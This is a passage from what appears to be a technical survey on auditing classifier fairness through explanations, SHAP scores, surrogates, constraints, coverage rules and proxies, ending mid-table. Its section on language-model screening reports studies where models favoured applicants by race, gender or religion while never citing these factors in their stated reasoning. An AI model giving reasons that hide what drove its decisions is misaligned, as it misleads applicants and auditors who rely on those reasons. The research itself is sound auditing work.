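Defenders of scores can reply that scores and explanations measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers this objection and answers that a score of zero for a feature of paramount importance would mislead people whatever the score was supposed to mean. That answer works well for the lender with three questions, but the objection has some force for the unemployed man. Being a man helps at his bank, which approves half of the instances with a man and a quarter of all instances. His non-zero score also proves something his explanation does not, which is that some decision depends on gender, though not necessarily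 the decision about him. If the bank's classifier ignored gender, fixing his gender would never change the average and his score would be zero. A score of zero, however, would not prove that the classifier ignores gender.

This proof requires exact scores and averages in which gender is independent of the other features. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) instead defines SHAP with averages over the actual population. At the bank that requires unbroken employment, fixing "man" then raises the average from 0.6 to 0.8, and a man with an unbroken record gets a gender score of 0.1 although the bank ignores gender. Programs also usually estimate the scores because exact ones take too long to compute. Marques-Silva and Huang's experiments suggest little or no correlation between SHAP's estimates and the exact values.

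Another defence is that imperfect tools can still be useful. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts many criticisms of XAI methods as guidance for future research but argues against "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until researchers have defined exactly what they measure. The argument is reasonable for a developer who wants a rough idea of what a model does, but less convincing for a bank that wants to use a low score as proof that it did not refuse someone because of her gender.

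Some critics of SHAP scores now want to repair them. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* argues that the fault lies in how SHAP applies Shapley values, not in the values themselves. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), a conference talk, presents a corrected version, nuSHAP.

Biradar and colleagues instead calculate scores from the minimal sufficient explanations, so a feature that is in none of them always scores zero. They propose three formulas:

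- the number of explanations that contain the feature;
- the same count, with each explanation weighted by one divided by its length;
- one divided by the length of the shortest explanation that contains the feature.

Among the three successful college applicants, Scott, Robin and April, April's hometown scores zero under all three formulas. Scott's hometown appears in four explanations and Robin's in three. All of these explanations have three elements, so the last formula gives both hometowns a score of 1/3, even though Scott would have lost his place without his rich hometown and Robin would not. To see this difference, an auditor also has to know that Scott has four explanations in total, so his hometown appears in all of them, while Robin has five.

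### Explaining a simpler copy

A surrogate is a simple model, often a decision tree, trained to imitate a complicated one. The auditor then explains the surrogate. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the original.

State and colleagues used their program ReasonX to look for bias in models that predict from the Adult data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They checked how many of 1,000 people's predictions could be reversed by changing only one or two of age, race and sex. They did this for an ordinary decision tree and for a surrogate of an XGBoost model. A tree's depth is the largest number of tests it can apply to one person.

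| Model | Depth | Fidelity | Age | Race | Sex | Age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 3 | – | 4.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Decision tree | 4 | – | 8.1% | 0.0% | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| Decision tree | 5 | – | 9.5% | 0.0% | 12.0% | 17.5% |
| Surrogate | 3 | 92.1% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| Surrogate | 4 | 94.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| Surrogate | 5 | 94.8% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 10.1% |

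These percentages are shares of dependent decisions among real people, which Ignatiev and colleagues' tests of XGBoost models did not measure.

The last column shows why an auditor should also change attributes together. In the depth-three surrogate, changing age alone reverses 5.1% of predictions and changing sex alone reverses 6.9%, so at most 12.0% can be reversed by changing just one of the two. But 13.2% can be reversed if both may change. At least 12 of the 1,000 people are therefore like Bob, whose college place depended on his gender and hometown jointly but on neither alone.

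State and colleagues conclude that the XGBoost model appears less affected by this kind of bias than the decision tree, but the evidence is weak. At depth three, the surrogate is more affected than the tree (13.2% against 4.3%). At depth five, the surrogate gives a different prediction from the XGBoost model for 5.2% of people, more than the 4.8% whose predictions depend on sex. Fidelity also measures how well the surrogate matches the XGBoost model on real people, while this test compares each person with an imaginary one who differs only in age or sex. The match may be worse for imaginary people.

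The zeros for race are no more conclusive. A tree of depth three contains at most seven questions, so it may leave out race because other questions improve its fidelity more. The XGBoost model could still use race in many of its small trees.

A surrogate is more useful for finding suspicious cases. If it treats two people who differ only in sex differently, the auditor can run the original model on both. If the original's results also differ, its decision depends on sex. ReasonX can check its results against the original model in a similar way. But if the surrogate treats such pairs alike, the original may still treat them differently. A sufficient explanation of the surrogate's decision has the same limit, because the original may decide differently in some of the cases the explanation covers. An auditor who wants to test a single decision doesn't need a surrogate, because the attribute-changing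 shortcut works on the original model.

Popoola and Sheppard's survey shows that an explanation can also be selected or built to look innocent, so an auditor should not rely on one supplied by the company under audit.

### When gender is spread through a text

A job application written in ordinary sentences has no box for gender, unlike some loan forms. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gender Bias in Explainability* that a text can reveal gender through pronouns, nouns such as "sister" or "actress", or only through context. An application might contain the name Maria, the word "she" and a mention of a women's chess club.

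Suppose a classifier rejects every application that contains a woman's name or the word "she". If an application contains both, its rejection has two explanations, the name and the word "she". Replacing only one of them doesn't change the decision, so an auditor who tests one word at a time will conclude that neither matters. The auditor has to treat all the words that reveal gender as a single protected attribute and change them together. If the auditor overlooks one, such as the name of a women's chess club, a classifier that can infer gender from it may still reject the applicant for being a woman, and the auditor may wrongly clear the decision.

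Exact explanations are also less meaningful for text. A set of words is sufficient only if every text with those words in the same places gets the same decision, and nearly all such texts are nonsense. Researchers therefore usually score each token (a word or part of a word) by its contribution to the result.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether these scores can reveal bias in classifiers that label online comments as toxic or not. They used two collections of comments, five language models and three protected attributes: race, gender and religion. In each comment, they replaced the words that identified one group with words for another and measured how much the predicted probability changed. They then computed token scores with 16 variants of common methods and recorded the largest absolute score among the words that identified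 a group. If token scores reveal bias, comments with high scores should show large changes in probability.

The best methods passed this test. One of them, occlusion, removes a word and measures how the prediction changes. Others measure how sensitive the prediction is to a word, but not whether the word pushes it up or down. Methods that tried to determine the direction performed considerably worse.

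A comparison with the judgements of language models shows the size of the effect. Wang and colleagues took 4,000 predictions by a model called Qwen3-4B about comments that mentioned race, and flagged some of them as biased in three ways:

| How they flagged predictions | Number flagged | Average change if flagged | Average change if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half by token score | 2,000 | 5.02 points | 0.09 points |
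| Qwen3-4B's own judgement | 86 | 0.07 points | 2.59 points |
| Judgement of a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B | 399 | 4.42 points | 2.35 points |

The changes are in percentage points of probability. When Qwen3-4B judged its own predictions, the ones it flagged changed less than the rest, the opposite of what accurate flags would show. The token scores separated the two groups of comments well, but the correlation between their yes-or-no flag and the size of the change was only 0.19.

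Token scores did not reliably show which of several models was fairest. Replacing the words in a sample of comments and measuring the change worked better and often took less computation. An auditor who can do this has little reason to rely on token scores to judge fairness, although the scores might help to find words that reveal the protected attribute but are missing from the auditor's list.

The scores may also be less reliable for one gender than for the other. Dhaini and colleagues tested six scoring methods with five language models on texts about men and texts about women. For all six methods, the scores could differ significantly between the two groups of texts in how accurately they reflected the model, how stable they were and how easy they were to read. These differences remained even when the models were trained only on unbiased texts.

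Wang and colleagues left out models that write out their reasoning before answering. The token scores for those models mostly pointed to the reasoning rather than the comment, which raises the question of whether an auditor can trust that reasoning.

### The reasons that language models give

Employers use language models to screen job applicants, and a model can give reasons for each decision in plain English. To check these reasons, researchers submit the same résumé under different names. This applies the attribute-changing shortcut to text, using the name as a signal of race or gender.

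Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested commercial and open models with real résumés and instructions not to discriminate. When the prompt contained little else, the models treated racial and gender groups almost equally. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of black over white applicants and women over men.

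Asking a model for reasons can change its decisions. When three commercial models judged applicants for a job at Meta with only a yes or no, they favoured black applicants by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason first, but came back when they were also told to be highly selective. The reasons a model gives may therefore not apply to the decisions it makes when it answers directly.

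Karvonen and Marks searched the stated reasons for keywords and had another language model, GPT-4o, read them, and found that none mentioned race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it invited black applicants and women to interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but the model never mentioned this in its reasoning.

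These pairs show that the stated reasons were not sufficient. Suppose a model rejects an applicant and gives too little management experience as the reason. If that reason were sufficient, the model would reject everyone with the same experience. But it invites an applicant whose résumé is identical except for the name, so neither the lack of experience nor any other set of facts that leaves out the name guaranteed the rejection.

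This argument assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same text, which is true of a classifier by definition but often not of a language model. If a model invites a borderline candidate half of the time, whatever the name, then its two answers for that candidate will differ by chance half of the time. Some of the 63 decisions may have changed for this reason. But chance would not consistently favour one group, so the overall gap is better evidence than any single pair.

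Karvonen and Marks also found evidence that the models' internal representations of race and gender caused the gaps. In the open models, they identified patterns of activity that distinguished black from white applicants and men from women, and set them to a neutral midpoint. The gaps then usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. This worked even when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership of a college's alumni network.

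*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for hidden biases. A language model suggests attributes that might affect a decision. For each one, it writes two versions of every application, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes it or suggests the opposite. The method reports a hidden bias if the decisions that differ between the two versions favour one version by more than chance would explain, and the tested model cites the attribute in at most 30% of those decisions. The paper tests seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

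In hiring, the hidden biases ranged from 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. All the gender biases favoured women, and all the race biases favoured black applicants. This agrees with Karvonen and Marks, but both teams used the same résumés, so the results are not fully independent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

One hidden bias concerned religion. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence in the application linked the applicant to a minority religion, but the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern when refusing one loan and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed them when approving the other.

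Many of the other biases did not count as hidden because the model's output cited the attribute too often. But output that described gender as "not a factor" also counted as citing it, so a mention of gender does not necessarily present it as a reason for the decision.

The 3.7-point figure is also a net effect, so the share of decisions that depended on religion could be larger. If religion turned 6% of decisions into approvals and 2.3% into refusals, the net effect would be 3.7 points, but 8.3% of decisions would have changed. To find that share, an auditor has to count the changes in both directions and allow for those that happen by chance.

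Other systems favour different groups. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 audit in which a résumé search system favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons and put black men at the greatest disadvantage. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a model gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The researchers compared 45 pairs of groups, so this difference may be among the largest they found. Still, an employer who interviewed everyone scoring at least 80 would usually reject the surgeon with a Hispanic man's name and interview the same surgeon with a South Asian woman's name.

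The text a model writes can also pass bias on to its readers. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) analysed nearly a million summaries that language models wrote of 1,073 résumés under different names. The bias came mainly from how the summaries evaluated the applicants rather than from the facts they reported, and it affected later hiring decisions. A recruiter who reads only the summary might never see the name and still be influenced by it. Human review may not correct a biased recommendation. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated models that preferred some races to others. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the model's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

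## When some combinations of features cannot occur

The definition of a minimal sufficient explanation covers every combination of values that a classifier can take as input, including some that no person can have. Cooper and Bousdira give the example of a bonus rule with three yes-or-no inputs: "male", "female" and "goals achieved". A learned program pays the bonus to anyone who is male and has achieved their goals, or who is female and has achieved their goals. If every employee is either male or female and nobody is both, the program pays exactly the employees who have achieved their goals.

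The basic test still finds that the bonus depends on gender. If an auditor takes a man who achieved his goals and changes only "male" from yes to no, the result is an imaginary employee who is neither male nor female, and the program does not award this employee the bonus. "Goals achieved" is therefore not sufficient, and the man's only explanation is {male, goals achieved}.

A constraint is a rule that excludes some combinations of feature values. Some constraints come from how programmers encode data, as with the two separate inputs for gender here. Others come from the world. For example, anyone on maternity leave is a woman and has a job. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) calls the assumption that every combination is possible "usually unsupportable".

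### Explanations over possible people

The natural remedy is to check only people who could exist. Write F_C for the set of instances that satisfy the constraints. A set S of the applicant's features is then sufficient when

∀x ∈ F_C: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S) → κ(x) = κ(v)

This definition differs from the original only in replacing F with F_C. In the bonus example, "goals achieved" now guarantees the bonus by itself, so the explanation no longer includes gender.

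Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, argue that explanations should not depend on what a classifier does with impossible inputs. They also show that an auditor can keep using ordinary software by assigning every impossible input the same decision as the applicant. An impossible input then can't make a set of facts insufficient. Assigning the opposite decision would be a mistake, because an explanation would then need enough facts to rule out every impossible input.

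Leaving out impossible people can shorten a sufficient explanation but never lengthen it. Facts that guarantee a decision for everybody also guarantee it for possible people, so each original explanation contains at least one new one. Contrastive explanations tend to get longer, because the changed features must describe somebody who could exist. In the bonus scheme, for example, "male" cannot change unless "female" changes too.

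The theorem about single decisions still holds, with the same proof, if we also restrict "dependent" to possible people. But the theorem about classifiers can fail. Its proof replaces one person's protected values with another's, and the result may not be a possible person.

### When one explanation covers more people than another

Constraints also create explanations that seem irrelevant. Suppose a clinic gives vitamins to anyone who is pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. If a man asks why he got none, "not pregnant" is a sufficient explanation. So is "man", since no man is pregnant, although the clinic's rule doesn't use gender.

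Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, call such explanations superfluous because they are sufficient because of the constraint, not the classifier. To remove them, they compare coverage, the set of possible people to whom an explanation applies. They discard an explanation if another covers everyone it covers and at least one more person. For example, they discard "man" because "not pregnant" covers all men and some women. If two explanations cover the same people, or each covers someone the other does not, they keep both.

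The coverage rule can greatly reduce the number of explanations. In an example adapted from Cooper and Amgoud, a student gets a prize for passing a course, which requires succeeding in at least 10 of 20 tests. If a student succeeds in all 20, any ten of those successes form a minimal sufficient explanation of the prize, giving 184,756 explanations. "Passed the course" covers everyone that any one of these explanations covers, plus other students, so the rule removes them all and keeps only "passed the course". Without constraints the rule has no effect, because an explanation could then cover more people than another only by using fewer of the same facts, and minimality already excludes the one with more facts.

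Cooper and Bousdira use the coverage rule to judge decisions for which no fair comparison exists. In one example, the law lets only women take a three-month parental leave, and a company pays a bonus to men but not to women. A woman who took the leave asks why she got no bonus. The auditor cannot change her gender alone, because no man can have taken the leave, so her refusal is not dependent. The company could offer her {parental leave} as an explanation that doesn't mention gender, since it refused everyone who took the leave. But {woman} covers both those women and the women who took no leave, so the coverage rule discards {parental leave} and keeps {woman}. This seems right, because the company would have refused her even if she had not taken leave.

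Ignoring constraints can also clear a decision wrongly. An adoption agency looks at whether a child is of the same race as each of two prospective parents, and whether the parents are of the same race as each other. In Cooper and Bousdira's example, only the match between the parents is a protected feature, because using it could discriminate against mixed-race couples. The agency accepts a couple if the child matches both parents, or if the child matches neither and the parents match each other. Whenever two of the three matches hold, so does the third, which leaves five possible families:

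| Child and first parent match | Child and second parent match | Parents match | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Yes | No | No | Reject |
| No | Yes | No | Reject |
| No | No | Yes | Accept |
| No | No | No | Reject |

The last two columns agree in every row, so the agency accepts exactly those couples who share a race. Yet the basic test clears its decision about the family in the top row. The only explanation for that decision is that the child matches both parents. This is sufficient because the agency would also accept an impossible family in which the child matches both parents but the parents don't match each other. Among possible families, {parents match} is sufficient too. It covers two rows and the original explanation covers only one, so {parents match} is the only explanation that remains.

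The false clearance applies only to this decision. An auditor who compared the bottom two rows would see that the agency's rule depends on the parents' match, because the two families differ only in that.

### Which constraints can change the verdict

Cooper and Bousdira work out when an auditor can safely ignore constraints. The answer depends on which features the constraints connect, and on whether the auditor is looking for an explanation without protected attributes or for one that contains them:

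| Constraints connect | An explanation without protected attributes | An explanation with a protected attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Only unprotected features | Exists either way or not at all | Can appear or disappear |
| Only protected features | Can appear | Can disappear |
| Protected and unprotected features | Can appear or disappear | Can appear or disappear |

The entries show what can happen when the auditor starts to take the constraints into account.

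If the constraints connect only unprotected features, changing a possible person's protected attributes always gives another possible person. The constraints therefore do not change the comparisons that decide whether a decision is dependent. The unprotected facts also never reveal a protected attribute in this case, so the coverage rule cannot replace an explanation that has no protected attributes with one that has them.

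Ruling out impossible combinations can add or remove explanations that contain protected attributes. For instance, a program asks for a medical certificate from anyone on sick leave who is a woman or has a job. For a woman with a job who is on sick leave, {woman, sick leave} is one explanation. But only people with jobs can be on sick leave, so {sick leave} is enough and the explanation no longer includes gender. A second program accepts anyone with exactly one spouse, and men with none. It would reject a man with two spouses, so being a man does not guarantee acceptance. If nobody can have more than one spouse, the program accepts every man, and {man} becomes an explanation.

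If the constraints connect only protected features, such as "male" and "female", they leave fewer comparisons in which the decision could change. They can therefore remove a decision's dependence on protected features but cannot create it. For example, a rule that withholds a bonus only from pregnant men no longer looks biased once the auditor excludes pregnant men.

Constraints of this kind also cannot produce an explanation with a protected attribute when the basic test has none. Suppose T is an explanation among possible people and contains a protected attribute. Adding the rest of the person's protected facts to T gives a set that is sufficient even in the basic test, because anyone who shares all of a possible person's protected values satisfies the constraints. Dropping unnecessary facts from this set then gives an explanation in the basic test. That explanation must contain a protected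 attribute, because otherwise it would be a smaller sufficient set inside T, and T is minimal.

The worst constraints are those that connect protected and unprotected features. They can hide a problem, as the adoption agency's rule shows, or raise a false alarm. Suppose a training course is free for anyone who has no job and is not on maternity leave, and maternity leave is a protected feature. The basic explanation for an unemployed person contains both facts, but nobody without a job can be on maternity leave, so {no job} is enough to explain the decision.

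Cooper and Bousdira prove that existential fairness, universal fairness and unawareness among possible people are still equivalent definitions of a fair classifier if no constraint connects protected and unprotected features. The proof again mixes one person's unprotected values with another's protected values. The mixture is possible because each set of values is possible by itself and no constraint connects them.

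### A home-working rule that never mentions gender

When constraints do connect protected and unprotected features, a rule can meet one definition of fairness but not the other. If the adoption agency accepts only couples who both match the child, every decision has an explanation that doesn't mention whether the parents match each other. But {parents do not match} also guarantees a rejection, because two parents of different races cannot both match the child. The rule is therefore existentially but not universally fair. Cooper and Bousdira point out that the agency could instead accept any couple in which at least one parent matches the child. That rule is universally fair, which makes the stricter one harder to defend. Such an alternative doesn't always exist. If a protected and an unprotected feature always have the same value, any decision explained by one is also explained by the other.

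Their home-working example separates existential fairness from constrained unawareness, which is unawareness checked only among possible people. A company lets employees work from home if they recently took parental leave, except for part-timers who took leave both before and after the birth. Gender is not part of the rule. But women who give birth must take both periods of leave, and part-time men cannot take both. These constraints leave 11 possible combinations of gender, hours and leave out of 16:

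| Leave | Hours | Who can be in this position | Home working |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full-time or part-time | Men and women | No |
| Before and after | Full-time | Men and women | Yes |
| Only before or only after | Full-time or part-time | Men | Yes |
| Before and after | Part-time | Women | No |

Men and women in the same position always get the same decision, so the rule satisfies constrained unawareness. But part-time men who take leave can always work from home, and part-time women never can.

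For a part-time woman who took both periods of leave, the explanation {part-time, leave before, leave after} guarantees refusal but covers only women in exactly her position. The explanation {part-time, woman} also guarantees refusal, and it covers part-time women who took no leave as well. The coverage rule therefore leaves only the explanation that contains gender. Likewise, for a part-time man who took leave only before the birth, the only remaining explanation of his permission is {man, leave before}. The classifier is therefore not existentially fair, although it never uses gender.

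### Does the coverage rule confuse association with use?

Whether this verdict is right depends on what the auditor wants to know. No part-time woman at this company can work from home, and that is important, but the company's rule does not use gender. The company refuses some part-time women because they took both periods of leave and others because they took none. {part-time, woman} covers more people only because it combines these two groups.

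In the clinic example, the coverage rule discarded an explanation that came from a constraint and kept the fact the clinic used. Here it discards the facts the company uses and keeps one the company doesn't use, so Cooper and Amgoud's reason for the rule fails in this case.

The verdict can also change while the classifier stays the same. If the company began to let part-time men take both periods of leave, its rule would refuse those men too, so {part-time, leave before, leave after} would cover men whom {part-time, woman} does not. The coverage rule would then keep both explanations, and the classifier would become existentially fair, although no decision about a woman had changed. Until then, the exception for part-timers could affect only women, so a defender of the coverage rule could call the change in verdict reasonable. That is a good argument for examining the company's leave policy,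 but it does not show that the classifier uses gender.

Constrained unawareness can also make the opposite mistake and clear a program that uses gender. To adapt another of Cooper and Bousdira's examples, suppose each employee has a staff number that ends in two digits, each 0 or 1. The two digits differ for women and match for men. One program reads only gender and pays a bonus to women. No two possible employees have the same digits but different genders, so the program satisfies constrained unawareness. The coverage rule does better here because it leaves {woman} as the only explanation of a woman's bonus. But it gives the same result for a program that reads only the digits and pays a bonus to everyone whose digits differ. The two programs make the same decision about every possible employee, so no test based on those decisions alone can identify which one uses gender.

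Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, prove that the basic test has a related problem. If the constraints ever let an unprotected feature reveal a protected one, there are two classifiers that agree on all possible people although only one of them makes dependent decisions. The proof constructs them:

1. Take a possible person whose unprotected facts reveal the protected attribute.
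2. Change only that attribute. The resulting twin is impossible.
3. Take any classifier without dependent decisions, and reverse its decision about the twin alone.

The altered classifier treats everyone who could exist as before, but its decision about the person now depends on the protected attribute because it treats the person and the impossible twin differently. For example, a programmer could alter the home-working rule to give permission to a part-time man who took both periods of leave. No such man exists, yet under the basic test, the decision to refuse the part-time woman permission would now count as dependent on her gender. Sonna and Grastien conclude that the basic definition is inadequate when there are constraints, and they propose one that also takes proxies into account.

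Constrained unawareness gives the same result for both of Cooper and Bousdira's classifiers. They prove that a classifier satisfies it exactly when there is at least one way to assign decisions to the impossible combinations of features that makes the classifier satisfy ordinary unawareness. Satisfying it therefore shows that a neutral rule could have produced the same decisions, but not that the company used one.

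Researchers who score the importance of features face the same choice. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) explains that scores based on realistic inputs can credit features the model never uses, while the alternative requires running the model on "impossible data points". The paper recommends choosing by purpose, since scores based on realistic inputs describe correlations in the data, while the alternative describes the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that only scores describing correlations in the data are available without access to the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects to unrealistic inputs because the model never trained on them and must extrapolate.

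That objection is weaker against a handwritten rule than against a neural network. If an auditor runs the home-working rule on the impossible part-time man, it refuses him, and the auditor can read the rule to confirm that gender plays no part. A neural network's output for him might be an accident of training. Inspecting how a program computes its decisions can help when the decisions alone are not enough. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) proves that no definition of proxy use based only on a program's inputs and outputs can satisfy four natural requirements, and offers a definition based on the program's structure instead.

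### Constraints that come from data

Cooper and Bousdira assume that the auditor already knows the constraints. An auditor could instead learn them from data, by treating any combination that never occurs as impossible. For example, Sonna and Grastien take from the German credit data the constraint that no female applicant is both single and borrowing for a car.

This is hard to believe of real borrowers, and the way the data record marital status may explain it. A code list published by SAS includes a code for single women, but the data described in R Documentation's *german* use only the other four codes, so they record no single women for any loan purpose. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* offers a corrected version because the widely used data contain coding errors. Sonna and Grastien's own illustrations include a woman, Hawa, with the combination of values that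 their constraint excludes.

A false constraint can hide discrimination. If the auditor assumed that no single women want cars, a bank could refuse all those who do without affecting the test's result. It is safer to use only constraints that follow from the encoding, the law or the meaning of the features.

Cooper and Amgoud also consider explanations that only have to hold for the cases in a dataset, which treats every other combination of features as impossible. These explanations are quick to compute, even when the classifier's workings are hidden, but they can contradict one another. In their example, a mouse is classified as a mammal because it gives milk to its young, and an eagle is classified as not a mammal because it lays eggs. Each explanation looks sufficient if the dataset contains no platypus, which both gives milk and lays eggs.

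### What the extra checks cost

The coverage rule makes the test much harder to compute. The auditor has to show that an explanation guarantees the decision, and also that no other sufficient set covers strictly more people. The complexity of each question depends on how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in it, which the subscripts count:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does the classifier satisfy constrained unawareness? | coNP-complete |
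| Does a given sufficient set survive the coverage rule? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a decision have an explanation without protected attributes? | In Σ₃ᵖ |
| Are all explanations of a decision free of protected attributes? | In Π₃ᵖ |
| Is the classifier universally fair? | In Π₃ᵖ |
| Is the classifier existentially fair? | In Π₄ᵖ |

For a single decision, the auditor asks whether there is a set of unprotected facts for which every rival set with a protected attribute fails. A rival fails if some person gets a different decision, or is covered by the original set but not by the rival. Asking this about every possible applicant adds another "for every" to the question. Nobody has shown that the last four questions are as hard as these upper limits allow, but Cooper and Bousdira accept that the complexity makes their definitions difficult to apply.

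Constrained unawareness is much easier to check. If an auditor can write both the classifier and the constraints as Boolean formulas, which is possible for random forests, for example, a single call to a SAT solver is enough. Write C(x) for "x satisfies the constraints" and N for the unprotected features. The solver looks for two people x and y such that

C(x) ∧ C(y) ∧ (xᵢ = yᵢ for all i ∈ N) ∧ κ(x) ≠ κ(y)

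If it finds none, the classifier satisfies constrained unawareness. When no constraint connects protected and unprotected features, the same call also shows whether the classifier satisfies existential and universal fairness, because the three definitions are then equivalent.

The call can also decide existential fairness under a weaker condition. Cooper and Bousdira call constraints loose if no possible person's unprotected facts imply a protected value that somebody with different unprotected facts also has. The coverage rule then cannot replace an explanation that contains no protected attributes with one that does, so constrained unawareness and existential fairness are equivalent, though universal fairness may still fail. Checking looseness is in Π₂ᵖ, but it involves only the constraints, so an auditor can do it once and reuse the result for any number of classifiers.

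Constraints that are not loose for everyone may still be loose for some people. In the home-working example, they are loose for the six combinations in positions open to both men and women. Since the rule satisfies constrained unawareness, those six decisions need no further check. The other five still need to be checked, because the employee's hours and leave reveal their gender.

### Changing "husband" to "wife"

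Another approach is to change linked features together. Suppose a census form records a man's relationship as "husband". Changing only his sex would give a female husband, which the form does not allow, so under constrained unawareness there is nobody to compare him with. In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) change "husband" to "wife" at the same time and check whether the decision stays the same.

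This provides a useful comparison where the constrained definition has none. Declaring the whole relationship feature protected would be cruder, because the auditor would also compare a husband with an unmarried woman. A difference in the classifier's decisions for those two might be due to marriage rather than sex.

The method needs a rule for what else should change when the protected attribute changes, and some rules are more disputable than others. One test by Akash and colleagues uses a hiring program whose only inputs are the rank of an applicant's college and years of experience. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank exceeds −5. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group puts an applicant in a college five places lower. An applicant from the 15th-ranked college with 12 years of experience scores −3 and gets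 the job. With the other ethnicity, the same applicant would come from the 20th-ranked college, score −8 and be rejected. Changing ethnicity and college rank together would change the decision for 2,250 of the 30,000 simulated applicants.

Under Cooper and Bousdira's definitions, the same program is fair. Any ethnicity can occur with any college rank, so no constraint links the two, and ethnicity appears in no explanation. The change from "husband" to "wife" follows from the meaning of the words, whereas the five places rest on a causal assumption about how ethnicity affects education. Cooper and Bousdira discuss a similar extension of their definitions, which also protects every feature that a protected attribute causes, directly or indirectly. They warn against protecting every feature that a constraint merely connects to a protected one. For example, employment should not be protected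 just because maternity leave requires a job.

For the hiring program, Akash and colleagues could read the link between ethnicity and college rank from the code that generated the population. For neural networks trained on real data, they acknowledge that they may not fully know such links, so some of their comparisons may be invalid.

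## Proxies for the protected attribute

A classifier that never receives gender always passes the explanation test, so a clean finding is certain before the audit begins. Its explanations can contain only its input features, so gender appears in none of them, and changing only gender cannot change a decision. Yet the bank that lends to anyone with an unbroken employment record approves 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women without knowing which applicants are women. Such classifiers are the usual case in practice, since the typical way to avoid treating people differently because of a protected attribute is to build models without it, as Sharma (2026) notes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*.

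Redlining is the best-known historical case. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) describes it as denying services to residents of neighbourhoods considered risky because of their racial or ethnic composition. If a program applied such a rule today, every refusal would have the explanation {neighbourhood}, and no explanation would include race.

In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, England used an algorithm to predict A-level grades, which decide university places. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) recount in *PreCoF* that it raised grades at small private schools and lowered them at larger state schools, which had a higher proportion of minority students. At the state schools, strong students' marks were capped by their classmates' weaker results. The algorithm performed well on accuracy, and nobody had designed it to disadvantage minorities. It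 could do so without using a student's ethnicity because it used the student's school, which was correlated with ethnicity.

### What it means to use a proxy

In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compares two sentences: "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" and "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". The first is about a statistical link between where people live and their race, while the second is about what a model does. People often confuse these two claims with each other and with a third, about why the model does it.

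Tschantz calls the statistical link capacity: how accurately someone could recreate the protected attribute from the feature. It is a matter of degree, and there are so many ways to measure it that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse almost any feature. At the bank, 80% of men and 40% of women have an unbroken record, so learning that an applicant has one doubles the odds that the applicant is a man. Sharma uses this ratio, known as a Bayes factor, to set a threshold. If a group makes up a proportion π of the population, a feature counts as a proxy when some value or range of values has a share of group members of at least

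T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where B is the Bayes factor that the auditor chooses as the limit. A fixed threshold, such as 95% of people with that value belonging to the group, would be much harder to reach for small groups. It requires a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half of the population, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%.

Sharma looks at the feature value that reveals the most about the protected attribute, because an average over all values can hide it. If 2 of 100 women and no men list a women's chess club on their applications, the club is a weak predictor of gender overall, but it identifies those two applicants as women with certainty. A complicated model can treat them differently on that basis.

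A feature that reveals a protected attribute does not by itself harm anyone. Weerts and colleagues point out that a program could probably predict skin colour from a set of photographs of faces, but that not every program trained on those photographs uses this information to anyone's disadvantage. An auditor therefore also has to know whether the model relies on the feature, and the explanations can show this. The theorem about classifiers applies to the employment record just as it does to gender, so some decision depends on the record if and only if the record appears in some explanation of some decision. The auditor can use the explanations to find which features a model uses, and population data to find which of those features reveal gender.

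It is harder to establish that a model relies on a feature because the feature predicts gender. Suppose that 90% of the men and 60% of the women who apply to the bank would repay, whatever their employment record:

| Employment record | Men who would repay | Women who would repay | All who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 72 of 80 | 24 of 40 | 96 of 120 (80%) |
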